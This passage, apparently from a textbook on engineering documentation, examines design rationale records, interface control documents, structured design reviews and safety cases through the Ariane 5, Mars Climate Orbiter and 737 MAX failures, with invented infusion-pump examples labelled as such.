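The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They could protect a variable by adding code to handle values outside the permitted range, but that code would take up processor time, and the unit's computer had a maximum workload target of 80%. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, reasoning that each of the three had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety.

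This reasoning was wrong for horizontal bias. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check how the unprotected variables would behave. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

Partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided to leave the three variables unprotected. In its foreword, the board praised the completeness and traceability of the programme's documents, but it found no reference in the source code to a justification for this decision. Given how much documentation an industrial project produces, the board concluded that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

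Tracing alone is not enough to make a design reviewable. The unit's software could comply fully with its specification, with every traceability link in place, because the specification did not mention the trajectory.

#### The record that would have exposed the assumption

The following decision record is a reconstruction, written as if the partners had completed it when they adopted the unit for Ariane 5. It does not appear in the board's report. The facts about the software and the rocket come from the inquiry, but the wording, the owner and the reopening events are invented. Option C is based on the board's later recommendation to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, and there is no sign that the partners considered it.

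| **Reconstruction** | **Unprotected variables in the alignment software** |
|---|---|
| Question | Which of the seven variables at risk of a conversion error should the software protect? |
| Options | A. Protect all seven. B. Protect four. C. Switch the alignment function off at lift-off, and protect whatever is still at risk |
| Criteria | Processor load of 80% or less; no shutdown on any planned trajectory; as few changes as possible from Ariane 4 |
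| Choice | B. Horizontal bias and two other variables stay unprotected |
| Assumption, with limit | Horizontal bias stays between −32,768 and 32,767 for as long as the alignment function runs, which includes about 40 seconds of flight |
| If the assumption is wrong | Both units shut down and the rocket loses guidance |
| Evidence | Ariane 4: no failure of this kind in flight. Ariane 5: **none; nobody has calculated the largest value** |
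| Owner | The supplier's software lead, jointly with the engineer responsible for the Ariane 5 trajectory |
| Events that reopen the choice | Use on another rocket; a new trajectory; any change to how long the alignment function runs |

A reviewer who read this page would have asked how large the horizontal bias gets on the Ariane 5 trajectory while the alignment function is running.

A rough estimate would have been enough to cause alarm. If horizontal bias grows in proportion to horizontal velocity (a simplification, since the board says only that the two are related), Ariane 5 would reach about five times Ariane 4's value at the same point in the flight. The conversion would then be safe only if Ariane 4's highest value, which somebody could have looked up, had been below about 6,550, a fifth of 32,767.

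The page might not have worked. Several organisations had already agreed that the margin was large, and an engineer who believed that might have written "large margin, from Ariane 4 experience" under "evidence", which a hurried reviewer might have accepted. The form makes the missing number easier to notice, but someone still has to insist on getting it.

Testing, like a decision record, could have saved the rocket. The supplier could have mounted the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the Ariane 5 flight, and the board was confident that this would have exposed the fault. It said the test wasn't done mainly because the specification left out the trajectory, so the same omission weakened both the reasoning and the testing.

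Engineers at another site simulated many complete flights, but with software that imitated the two units. They had planned to connect the real units but changed their minds in 1992. The board accepted that their arguments for the change were technically valid but thought it risky to assume that earlier qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had proved the units suitable. Simulations with the real units could have revealed the failure.

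#### What the board recommended

Two of the board's 14 recommendations deal directly with recorded reasons. In R9, the board recommends that reviews of specifications, code and justification documents include people from outside the project and "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". On Ariane 5, a reviewer who followed R9 would have asked for the calculation behind the "large margin" instead of checking that someone had completed the analysis of the seven variables.

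R12 begins "Give the justification documents the same attention as code" and asks for better ways of keeping the two consistent. An outdated reason can mislead a reviewer just as an outdated trace link can. Teams can control changes to reasons as they already do for code, by keeping both in one place and requiring anyone who changes a conversion to reread its record.

The full text of R5, in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, is more specific. Reviewers of the flight software should identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values the equipment supplies, and check each one against the restrictions on that equipment's use. R10 calls for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. Without that data, reviewers following R5 would have had the same trouble as the original engineers, because they could have found the assumption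 but not tested it.

### Why designers seldom write their reasons down

Stefik and fellow researchers interviewed and observed people who create and use design documents for heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems. Those who consulted the documents often wanted to know why the designers had made a decision, but the documents often didn't include the reason.

The main obstacle is that the person who does the writing is not the one who benefits, a problem Gotel and Finkelstein also found with the origins of requirements. Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten (2008), in *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, point out that the original designers have often moved to other work by the time someone needs their reasons. Designers also make their most important choices when they are busiest. When Falessi and colleagues suggested that people record their reasons at the time, a typical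 reply was "We already have a lot of problems!"

They propose estimating the return on a record by multiplying the probability that someone will need it by the benefit if they do, then dividing by the effort of writing it. Suppose the pump's battery record takes an hour to write and would save 20 hours if the motor changed, which has a one in four chance. The expected return is 0.25 × 20 ÷ 1, or five hours saved for each hour spent. The manufacturer benefits, but an engineer who writes the record and then changes jobs doesn't get that hour back.

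Falessi and colleagues list further obstacles. When writers can't tell what a later reader will need, they try to write down everything, which takes too long. Some experts regard their knowledge as their own property and see no advantage in sharing it. A record can also stop matching the design, which is the problem behind R12.

Writing down the reasons for a design can also interrupt the design work. In Sutcliffe and Ryan's session on the gas jet, 31% of the designers' talk was about the QOC notation, compared with 29% about requirements such as cost and safety and 24% about alternative designs. They argued, for example, over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. The designers had only about 20 minutes of teaching and 15 minutes for the task, and the researchers attributed much of the distraction to the method being new.

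Eight months later, none of the seven designers who sent further comments had used QOC again. Five said they had not had the opportunity, as most of their work involved extending existing software, and two said the method was inappropriate. None expected to use it in future, partly because they thought it took too much time for what it offered. Their managers had not encouraged them to use it, so the study can't show what would have happened with proper training and support, but it suggests that a short seminar won't change how people work.

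Students were more positive in an earlier study, Jørgensen and Aboulafia's *Perceptions of Design Rationale*. The 23 students, who had some design experience, worked with the same approach for two weeks and generally used it well. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan, the students found it very useful for organising and documenting a design but less useful for communication and reflection. Two weeks is long enough to get past initial confusion over the notation, though students on a course also have more reason to persist than an engineer with a deadline.

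It's hard to tell how much these obstacles matter compared with the benefits. *Design rationale* (2008), a survey of research on software, found that after more than 30 years of work, many and perhaps most research projects on rationale had involved little or no testing with real users or data. Researchers had also done few studies of what practitioners wanted from such records.

Designers are probably most likely to record their reasons when doing so helps them. Fischer and colleagues ask that rationale help designers improve their own work and cooperate with others. For example, an engineer who has to write a number next to "large margin" may immediately find that nobody has calculated it. A manager can also refuse to accept a choice until its rationale is recorded, much as Parnas and Clements wanted no decision to count until it was in the documents.

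### Recording during the work or afterwards

An engineer who records a choice as it happens still remembers the rejected options and the doubts. A missing number is also easiest to find then, since nobody has built anything yet. But recording interrupts the work, and the result can be messy. Sutcliffe and Ryan numbered the items in the gas jet diagram in the order the group thought of them, and the sequence jumped between options, criteria and links. A reviewer wouldn't want to read the discussion in that order.

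Recording the rationale afterwards avoids the interruption and gives a tidier account, of the kind Parnas and Clements recommended. But Falessi and colleagues observe that once rationale is postponed, other work comes first and it may never get written. A writer who already knows which option won is also likely to remember the arguments for it more readily than the doubts. On Ariane 5, someone who wrote up the decision a year later might well have recorded a large margin of safety in good faith, having forgotten that it was a guess.

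A reasonable compromise is to take ten minutes when making the choice to record what people forget first: the rejected options, the assumptions and their limits, and whatever nobody has checked yet. Someone can tidy the wording before the review. Any reason added later should have its own date, so that a reviewer can tell which reasons existed when the team made the choice.

### Which reasons readers need

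One way to reduce the work is to record less. Falessi and colleagues suggest choosing what to record by asking who will use it and for what. They describe five uses:

- Designers can check whether they have misunderstood the available solutions.
- Requirements analysts can find out that they have misread a requirement.
- Reviewers can check the design.
- Maintainers can see whether a new requirement conflicts with an old decision.
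- Designers and managers can estimate what a change will affect.

The group tested this idea further in two controlled experiments, published in 2013, with 75 master's students in total. An item's value depended on its category (such as assumption or related requirement) and on the reader's task, so an assumption that one reader needed might be of little use to another. Keeping only the items that readers had needed at least half the time cut the record to about half its full length, on average across the tasks.

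Halving the work might persuade more engineers to do it, though students working on set tasks may not need the same things as engineers responsible for a real product. A bigger problem for safety-critical designs is that the 50% cut-off is based only on how often readers need an item, not on what happens if it's missing. Hardly anyone would have needed the limit on horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but on the first flight of Ariane 5 it would have been worth more than all the other items together. The group's 2008 formula handles this better because it multiplies the probability by the benefit. A team that wants shorter records could leave out the arguments for options that nobody is likely to revisit, and keep every assumption whose failure could hurt someone.

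Even a full record leaves many questions unanswered. In a 1996 study, Karsenty gave designers who were reusing an earlier design documents that described it and explained the reasons behind it. Sutcliffe and Ryan report that the documents answered 41% of the designers' questions, including questions about the reasons for decisions and the possible alternatives.

This was a single study, and later accounts differ on its subject. Sutcliffe and Ryan place it in mechanical engineering, while Falessi and colleagues say it covered the maintenance of a nine-month-old software project. Like trace coverage, the percentage gives every item the same weight, so it is a weak measure of how much such documents help a reviewer find errors.

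Some of the unanswered questions were about how the design carried out its functions, and others were about the properties of its interfaces. The Ariane board found a similar gap in the specification of the inertial reference system, which did not list the operating limits that resulted from how the system was built. The board wanted such a list to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and thought that a list for this system would have shown that it was unsuited to the Ariane 5 trajectory.

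## Writing down what one part of a system promises another

The engineers who reused Ariane 4's guidance unit in Ariane 5 needed to know its operating limits, but nobody had declared them. Such limits belong in the interface control document (ICD) that the teams on both sides of the interface agree on.

Errors are common at the boundaries between teams because each team can be right by its own documents. Suppose the infusion pump's air sensor team uses 5 volts to mean "line clear", so that a broken wire, which gives 0 volts, will stop the pump. The motor controller's team assumes that 5 volts means "air". Both parts pass their own tests, but together they stop the pump when the line is clear and keep it running when there is air in the line. Neither team's specification contains a mistake, so a reviewer has to compare the two to find the problem.

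Leveson found that in most of the five spacecraft losses she studied, the parts met their specifications but failed in combination. She chose accidents that involved software, so her cases can't show how common this pattern is. Better evidence comes from Lutz, who counted errors on Voyager and Galileo and found that misunderstood interfaces were among the main sources of the dangerous ones.

### Finding the interfaces

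A system with n parts has at most n(n − 1)/2 interfaces between pairs of parts. Each part could connect to n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Twelve subsystems give 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 possible interfaces, and 24 subsystems give 276.

Most systems have fewer real interfaces than that, and engineers find them with an N-squared diagram, a grid that lists the same parts down the side and across the top. Lalli, Kastner and Hartt (1997) show one for 12 pieces of orbital equipment, including thrusters, solar arrays, antennas and gyroscopes, in the NASA manual *Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control*. They mark each cell as electrical, mechanical, or a supplied service such as power or cooling. The manual has a fourth category for software.

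Here is a smaller grid for five parts of the pump, which have ten possible pairs.

| | Motor controller | Motor | Air sensor | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battery** | Power | – | Power | Power |
| **Motor controller** | | Drive current | Signal | Signal |
| **Motor** | | | Vibration | – |
| **Air sensor** | | | | – |

Seven of the ten pairs are real interfaces. The easiest to miss is the one between the motor and the air sensor, which share no wire or bracket. But if the motor shakes the tube, the sensor may report air that isn't there. Lalli and colleagues warn about such cases, including noise that travels from one component to another through the structure. A plan can also have hidden interfaces, such as when an AI system proposes a step that changes something another system relies on.

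This grid doesn't show direction. To add it, engineers use the whole square, with outputs along the rows and inputs down the columns. Twelve parts then have 132 cells to consider, because what the controller sends the alarm and what the alarm sends back go in separate cells.

### What the document contains

An interface requirement states what the two parts must achieve together, such as "The controller must be notified of air in the line within half a second". The interface control document states how they do it, including which wire they use, which voltage means air, and how often the sensor checks. Separating the requirement from these details lets the teams change the wire without reconsidering how fast the pump must react.

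In practice, a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. The outline for an interface requirements document in NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* includes sections for coordinate systems, units, tolerances and conversions, which many teams would put in the control document. A reviewer should look for the content regardless of the document's title.

Suppose the pump also reports its delivery rate to a hospital's monitoring computer. The document for that interface might contain the following invented entries.

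| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | Rate at which the pump is delivering the drug |
| Units | Millilitres per hour |
| Coordinate frame | Flow towards the patient is positive |
| Range | −10 to 1,000 (the pump draws back slightly when it stops) |
| Timing | One message a second; the computer raises an alert after three seconds without one |
| Behaviour in a fault | The pump sends "no valid reading", never zero |
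| Limits of valid use | Not accurate below 1 ml per hour or in the first 10 seconds |
| Owners | Pump software lead; hospital systems lead |
| Open items | Code for a low battery; pump team to supply it by 1 March |

The fault entry matters because a zero could mean either that the infusion has stopped or that the pump has lost its reading, and a nurse would respond differently to each. On a spacecraft, where the coordinate frame is more literal, the two teams have to agree which way each axis points and where it starts. Otherwise, one team might read the other's push to the left as a push to the right.

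Lalli and colleagues think an interface document should contain enough for a reader to judge, from the document alone, whether the two sides will fit, even when every dimension is at its worst permitted value. Any further detail gives the teams more to maintain and may confuse them. Lalli's group looked at documents from across the US government and found that the information needed to control an interface rarely made up more than half of the contents.

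They also prefer several short documents to one long one, because fewer people then have to agree on each. But one interface can involve several disciplines. If a bolt carries both load and heat, the structural and thermal engineers may each describe it correctly in separate documents and miss a conflict between the two.

### Agreeing, freezing and changing it

The procedure Lalli and colleagues recommend starts with choosing a custodian for the document, ideally someone with no stake in either side. The custodian sends a draft to everyone affected, who have up to 30 working days to comment. A working group settles the disagreements, and its members need the authority to commit their organisations, since otherwise every decision has to wait for approval from someone outside the group. The Aerospace Corporation's *2.2.4*, a task list for space programmes, also calls for the government to lead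 the process so that it can resolve conflicts between contractors.

Participants have two weeks to respond after the custodian proposes how to settle the comments. The manual allows the custodian to treat silence as agreement if everyone knew this beforehand. This speeds up the process, but a signed document may then include entries that one side never read.

Before anyone signs, an engineer checks that the two sides' definitions are compatible and keeps the analysis on file. The owners of both sides then sign, which freezes the document, or "baselines" it. Lalli and colleagues advise doing this once the document holds about 10% of the information it needs. Freezing it this early puts both teams on the same version and formally records the gaps. Each gap gets an entry that states what is missing, who will supply it and by when, with provisional limits where possible. If the pump's battery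 will weigh between 180 and 250 g, for example, the case designer can allow for 250 g and carry on. According to the manual, the document should be about 80% complete at the preliminary design review and 99% near the critical design review.

Anyone who later wants a change sends the custodian a request explaining the reason for the change and what would happen without it. If the custodian accepts the request, everyone affected sees the old and new wording. NASA's guidance on interface management requires unanimous approval for any interface that needs all sides' consent. Giving each team a veto makes approval slow, but a majority vote could leave the outvoted team with a part that no longer fits.

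The teams still have to check that what they build matches the document they signed. Under the manual, contractors should mark on their own drawings every feature that would affect an interface if changed. Each delivered item should also be tested or measured against the document, by an independent third party if feasible.

Testing the two parts together is also useful, but it can't replace testing each against the document. If two teams misread the units in the same way, their parts will pass a joint test, and the mistake will appear only when someone replaces one of the parts.

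### Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter was meant to study Martian weather and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander. It reached Mars on 23 September 1999, passed behind the planet while firing its main engine, and was never heard from again. Lockheed Martin operated the spacecraft from Denver, and JPL navigated it from California.

The Mars Climate Orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar array, and the wheels spun faster as they countered the push. To slow them, the orbiter fired small thrusters, which also nudged it off course. Ground software calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and put it in a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the software interface specification, the file's interface control document,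 required impulse in newton-seconds, but the software supplied it in pound-force seconds.

One pound-force second is 4.448 newton-seconds. For a firing of 10 newton-seconds, an invented figure, the software would have correctly recorded 10 ÷ 4.448 = 2.248 pound-force seconds, and the navigation software would have read that as 2.248 newton-seconds. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch, so the firing would have changed its speed by 10 ÷ 629 metres per second, or 15.9 millimetres per second, but the navigators' model would have shown 3.6. The missing 12.3 millimetres per second, about 78% of the change, would put the orbiter about 106 km from its modelled position after 100 days, ignoring gravity and any later correction.

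The navigators aimed for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars. In the last week their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before the engine fired they calculated that the altitude could be as low as 110 km. The orbiter could survive down to about 80 km. When engineers later redid the calculation with the right units, they got 57 km.

Besides the units error, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The original plan had the orbiter turn over once a day to cancel out the sunlight's effects, but engineers dropped this and nobody told the navigators. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, which is only a rough assumption, the expected number of firings would have lowered the orbiter by about 12 to 17 km instead of 169, and it would probably have survived. The board still named the units error as the single root cause,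 but it was using a NASA definition under which the root cause is the first controllable error in the chain, not necessarily the most important one.

#### How the wrong units got in

Accounts differ on whether the specification stated the units. Leveson cites an article by James Oberg claiming that JPL never specified them. The developers said that the specification did require metric units, which agrees with the board's account. Their account is fairly convincing because a specification without units would have given them a good excuse.

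They said they had reused software from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor. Its thruster equation included the conversion factor of 4.45, but as part of a longer expression with no clear comment. The new orbiter had a different size of thruster, so they replaced the equation with the manufacturer's, which was in pounds, and lost the conversion. A one-line comment explaining why the number was there might have kept the conversion from being lost.

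#### The checks that missed it

Several checks could have exposed the error. The developers gave the explanation below for the acceptance test, and the board gave the explanations for the other checks.

| Check | What it could have shown | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test of the ground software | Output too small by a factor of 4.45 | The testers compared it with a hand calculation that contained the same error |
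| End-to-end test, from thruster data to predicted course | A predicted course that did not match the push | Apparently nobody ran one |
| Comparison with the orbiter's own figures | A mismatch, since the software on board used metric units | The navigators did not know until long after launch that the orbiter sent these figures |
| Radio tracking | An unexplained push | It directly measured only motion along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly across that line |
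| Formal problem report | A discrepancy that someone had to resolve | The team relied on e-mail |

Other faults in the file delayed the discovery. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the file because its format was wrong, so they estimated the pushes themselves from e-mails listing when the thrusters fired. They began using the corrected file in April 1999, and within a week they could see that something was underestimating the effect of the firings, which left them five months to find the cause.

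But the team that navigated the orbiter in flight had joined shortly before launch and had attended neither the preliminary nor the critical design review. They assumed the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor. Estimates based only on Doppler data, which measure speed along the line to Earth, kept placing the orbiter closer to Mars than other estimates did, and nobody resolved the difference. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an extra manoeuvre to raise the orbiter but had not prepared for one, and the commands already on board left no time for it.

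The interface document for this file gave the right unit, but nobody verified that the software complied with it, so a better-written document would not have saved the orbiter. Someone who had read the specification but not the code could have checked this with one known firing, by calculating the expected value in newton-seconds and comparing it with the number in the file. The acceptance test included a similar hand calculation, but it repeated the error, so it wasn't an independent check.

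In the board's second report, NASA listed an interface control process that the project either did not complete or did not carry out rigorously enough. The board's Phase I recommendations for Mars Polar Lander, which was still in flight, included a table for verifying every requirement, including those in interface control documents. The board also wanted the people who would use the ground software's output to sign it off. In a trace audit like the one on the infusion pump, the units requirement would have counted as linked to the software and, wrongly, to a passed test. To catch the error, an auditor would have had to ask where the test's expected values came from.

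### Definitions that a computer can check

Many teams now write at least part of an interface in a form that software can read. Programmers use Protocol Buffers, a format from Google, to list the fields in a message and the type of each, such as text or a whole number. A tool generates code for both sides from the same file. Web developers describe their services in OpenAPI, which can also set a minimum and maximum for each number. Space agencies have XTCE, a standard format for describing the data a spacecraft sends and the commands it accepts, with places for units and valid ranges. For larger designs, engineers can model the parts and their connections in SysML, whose second version came out in 2025, and use tools to check for mismatches.

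With these tools, some old mistakes are much harder to make. If one team sends text where the other expects a number, an automatic check can reject it before anyone runs the system. A format check would probably also have caught some of the errors that made the orbiter's file unusable for four months.

The units error is harder to catch. A type check would have passed it, because the file had a number where a number belonged. Adding a unit label to the file might not have helped, since the software could have written "newton-seconds" beside a value in pound-force seconds. Some programming languages, such as F#, can attach units to the numbers inside a program and reject code that mixes them. That would have exposed the error if the programmer had marked the manufacturer's equation as being in pounds, but not if they had marked it as metric out of habit. F# also discards the units once it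 has checked the program, so it can't check the unit of a number in somebody else's file.

Whether a range check catches a unit error depends on how narrow the range is. If every real firing gives between 5 and 20 newton-seconds, the values in pound-force seconds run from about 1.1 to 4.5, and the check rejects them all. If firings vary between 1 and 20 newton-seconds, a firing of 10 newton-seconds becomes about 2.2 pound-force seconds and passes. A range catches every error of this kind only if its maximum is less than 4.448 times its minimum.

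No such check can show whether the two teams mean the same thing by a correctly labelled number. The pump might send the hospital's computer the rate the nurse chose instead of the rate it is delivering. Both rates are in millilitres per hour and fall within the range. If the tube is blocked, the screen will still show the chosen rate of 50 while the patient gets nothing. Someone has to pinch the tube during a test and watch the screen to find this error.

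## Turning the records into a review that can find errors

A team can file every record described so far and still leave a reviewer with little chance of finding an error. Suppose the infusion pump's file runs to 3,000 pages and the reviewer has a week. At two minutes a page, reading it once would take 100 hours.

More readers could get through all the documents, but that alone would not bring together facts scattered across them. To work out how much drug can still reach the patient after a nurse presses stop, someone needs the pump motor's stopping time from a test report, the highest delivery rate from the requirements, the stretch of the tubing from a supplier's data sheet, and the time the controller takes to recover from a crash from a software design note. Each document may be correct, but the patient's safety depends on the total amount delivered after the stop, which nobody has written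 down.

### Preparing the review

Somebody should have the authority to postpone a review, because reviewers who start with a bad file spend their time finding out what the design is. For the pump, reasonable conditions for starting would be:

- One document describes the whole function under review and lists every other document that bears on it.
- Every analysis names the version of the design it covers, and that is the version under review.
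- The assumptions are in one list, including the ones nobody has checked.
- Each known gap has an owner and a date.
- The design can still change. Once the factory has ordered the parts, a serious finding is unwelcome.

The reviewers then choose which claims to check. As with tracing, safety claims come first, especially those that rest on something new, reused or changed late. Adding a few claims at random keeps the designers from predicting which ones will go unchecked.

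Each claim goes to a named reviewer with a narrow question, such as "What is the longest the motor has ever run on after the stop key, and at what rate was it running?" The reviewer has to open the test data to answer that, whereas a request to "review the safety file" invites skimming.

The last job is to log what the reviewers checked and how. Here are some invented entries.

| Claim | How the reviewer checked it | Result |
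|---|---|---|
| The motor halts within 0.5 seconds of the stop key | Read the raw test data | Longest delay 0.3 seconds, but every test ran at 100 ml an hour |
| The air alarm sounds within two seconds | Repeated the test | Confirmed |
| The tubing releases no more than 0.5 ml as it relaxes | Read the supplier's data sheet | Figure matches; nobody has measured it |
| The casing survives a one-metre drop | Not checked | – |

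Without the log, a manager who sees the signed approval will probably assume that somebody repeated all four tests.

### Questions that reviewers can't answer with "yes"

In *Active Design Reviews*, Parnas and Weiss (1985) argued that reviews failed partly because a reviewer could get through one without doing anything. In the usual pattern they described, designers deliver a mass of documents three or four weeks before the review. The reviewers, many of them administrators with no training in software, read what they can, which is often very little, then sit through a presentation, ask some questions and help to write a list of suggestions. Nobody is responsible for any particular part, and a reviewer who is lost can avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet.

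Parnas and Weiss replaced the big meeting with questionnaires, which they tried on the software for the A-7E aircraft. One module dealt with the devices connected to the aircraft's computer. Its interface had 23 parts, and each got its own review. A device expert checked whether the designers' assumptions would hold for any likely replacement device. A programmer who had worked with such devices checked whether the list of assumptions was complete enough to write programs from. An avionics programmer compared the assumptions with the functions the module offered. Parnas and Weiss thought this last reviewer might do better without knowing the devices, presumably because someone unfamiliar with them would find it harder to fill gaps in the documents from memory.

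Much of the review's effectiveness depends on how the questions are worded. One question was, "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" To answer it, the reviewer has to find the assumptions and name them. If the question had been whether such an assumption existed, a reviewer who had read nothing could have written "yes".

Comparing records can reveal errors only if the designers have written the same thing down twice, in different ways. In the A-7E aircraft's software, one function told other programs whether the system was in a given mode. The designers separately listed their assumption that mode changes are instantaneous. If they had left that out, a careful reviewer comparing the list with the function should have asked what the function reports during a change.

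After the reviewers return their questionnaires, the designers read them and question the reviewers in small meetings. Reviewers may have to defend their answers, including the favourable ones. The discussion continues until the designers and reviewers understand each other, though they need not agree.

Parnas and Weiss wrote that they found "many more errors" this way than a conventional review would have, but they gave no counts and ran no comparison. *Active design reviews*, a University of Washington lecture slide, cites a rule of thumb from the software researchers Barry Boehm and Victor Basili that a related method, in which each reviewer reads from an assigned perspective, catches 35% more defects than undirected reviews.

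The weakness is that the designers write the questions. A team that never thought about what happens when the pump's controller crashes won't ask a reviewer about it. Parnas and Weiss guarded against this by also asking a few people for overall reviews. Independent reviewers should write some of the questions themselves. That would also help reviews weigh arguments rather than tick off checks, as the Ariane board wanted.

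### An argument that a reviewer can attack

Questionnaires test the documents one part at a time. An assurance case brings the parts together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When that property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. British regulators have long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms, and AI developers have begun adapting them to the training of models.

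Here is a small one for the pump. The numbers are invented.

- **Claim:** after a nurse presses stop, the pump delivers no more than 1 ml.
  - **Argument:** drug can keep flowing only while the motor runs on or the stretched tubing relaxes. The most the two can deliver together is 0.14 + 0.50 = 0.64 ml.
    - **Sub-claim 1:** the motor halts within 0.5 seconds. At the top rate of 1,000 ml an hour, or 0.28 ml a second, it delivers 0.14 ml in that time.
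      - **Evidence:** 50 timed stops, the longest 0.3 seconds.
    - **Sub-claim 2:** the relaxing tubing releases no more than 0.5 ml.
      - **Evidence:** the supplier's data sheet.

The review can start with the evidence. According to the review log, all 50 stops took place at 100 ml an hour, a tenth of the top rate, and a faster motor may take longer to halt. Fifty stops could also miss an intermittent fault. A fault that affects one press in 20 would fail to appear in 50 independent tries about 8% of the time (0.95^50).

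Next, sub-claim 1 depends on the unstated assumption that the software is running. Suppose a separate timer cuts the motor's power five seconds after the controller freezes. Five seconds at the top rate is 1.39 ml, so the claim fails even without counting any volume from the tubing. That figure is in the software design note, which the case doesn't mention.

The argument depends on the word "only". If the syringe is above the patient and its plunger has come loose from the motor, gravity can empty it whether or not the motor is running. No test of the stopping time would reveal this.

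A reviewer can also accept everything that supports the claim and still object to the claim itself. For example, a millilitre is a trivial amount of some drugs, but it is half an hour's dose for a patient on 2 ml an hour.

Anyone who read the whole file and thought hard could have found all four objections. The tree makes them easier to find because each applies to a specific line the manufacturer has committed to. But the manufacturer wrote the tree to persuade, and a reviewer who follows it from top to bottom without questioning it will overlook the same problems the manufacturer did.

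### The 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people aboard the two flights died. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified in March 2017 as a variant of a design from 1967.

The aircraft had a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. It relied on a single sensor measuring angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains that when this sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilot corrected this with the electric trim switch and let go,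 MCAS reset, waited five seconds and pushed again by the same amount, regardless of the stabilizer's current position.

#### How the function changed

Boeing had used a version of MCAS on a military tanker, and put MCAS on the MAX mainly to meet the handling rules for tight turns at high speed. In flight tests, Boeing found the aircraft's behaviour near a stall unacceptable, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. In 2016 it also made MCAS more powerful under some conditions but sent the FAA no documents detailing the change, according to *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), which covered a timeline by the US transportation department's inspector general.

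The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, gives the fullest account of the paperwork. Boeing's engineers had analysed failures using Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which covered only high speed. Revision D added low speed, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Nobody had updated the safety assessment after Revision C, and the team saw no documented safety analysis of the later software. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speed therefore required no new assessment.

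Boeing also relied heavily on two other assumptions. The first was that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot should be able to handle. The second was that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would undo each before the next. On the accident flights, the crews didn't manage to undo each activation in time, and the movements added up.

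#### Who received which facts

The table combines the technical review's findings with press accounts of the inspector general's timeline.

| Fact | Where Boeing recorded it | Who at the FAA learned of it before certification |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS now worked at low speed | Later software requirements, but not the certification plans or preliminary safety assessment | Flight-test staff did; key certification engineers did not |
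| Which signals fed MCAS, and how far it could move the stabilizer | Scattered among revisions of documents for the previous 737 | Technical staff could not have learned it from the documents submitted |
| Assumptions behind the hazard analysis | Internal coordination sheets | The FAA received a summary, too late to influence the design |
| How failures combine across the aircraft | An internal analysis | Boeing did not have to submit it |
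| That MCAS existed at all | Removed from the draft crew operating manual | The board that set pilot training was not fully aware of it |

The official who approved taking MCAS out of the pilots' manuals told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reported that several FAA certification engineers said they first got a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash.

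So the FAA as an organisation knew a good deal about MCAS. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that it was hard to assess whether Boeing had fully shown compliance, because of "extensive and fragmented documentation" and the lack of any top-down evaluation of the function. It also thought that if FAA engineers had understood MCAS properly, they would probably have demanded a separate paper on this new use of the stabilizer, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main pitch control.

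The certification rules encouraged the scatter. For a variant, engineers look at what has changed and what the change affects. Boeing hadn't changed the angle-of-attack sensor and MCAS didn't affect it, but the sensor did affect MCAS, and the rules had no category for that. An earlier analysis had rated the loss of one sensor combined with a false reading from the other as catastrophic. Because that was already the worst rating, the engineers didn't study a single false reading separately or reopen the analysis when Boeing added MCAS.

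#### Whether one document would have helped

A reviewer with a single up-to-date description of MCAS could have asked what it does when one sensor reads too high and stays there. To answer that, the reviewer would have needed the software requirements, the sensor connections, the assumptions about pilots and the list of other alarms that sensor would set off.

There is some evidence that an integrated analysis can find problems. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA went through an integrated safety analysis of MCAS and found another possible failure, an extremely unlikely flight control computer fault that would have required prompt action from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor to catch it. However, it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the integrated analysis, because the FAA says its whole re-examination took more than 60,000 staff hours, and everyone involved knew that the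 system had killed people.

The technical review recommends that the FAA refuse descriptions of a function that are "fragmented among several documents". Its standard for safety analyses is looser and, I think, broadly more practical. They may span several documents if these are well organised and clearly record the results for the function as a whole.

#### What the paperwork does not explain

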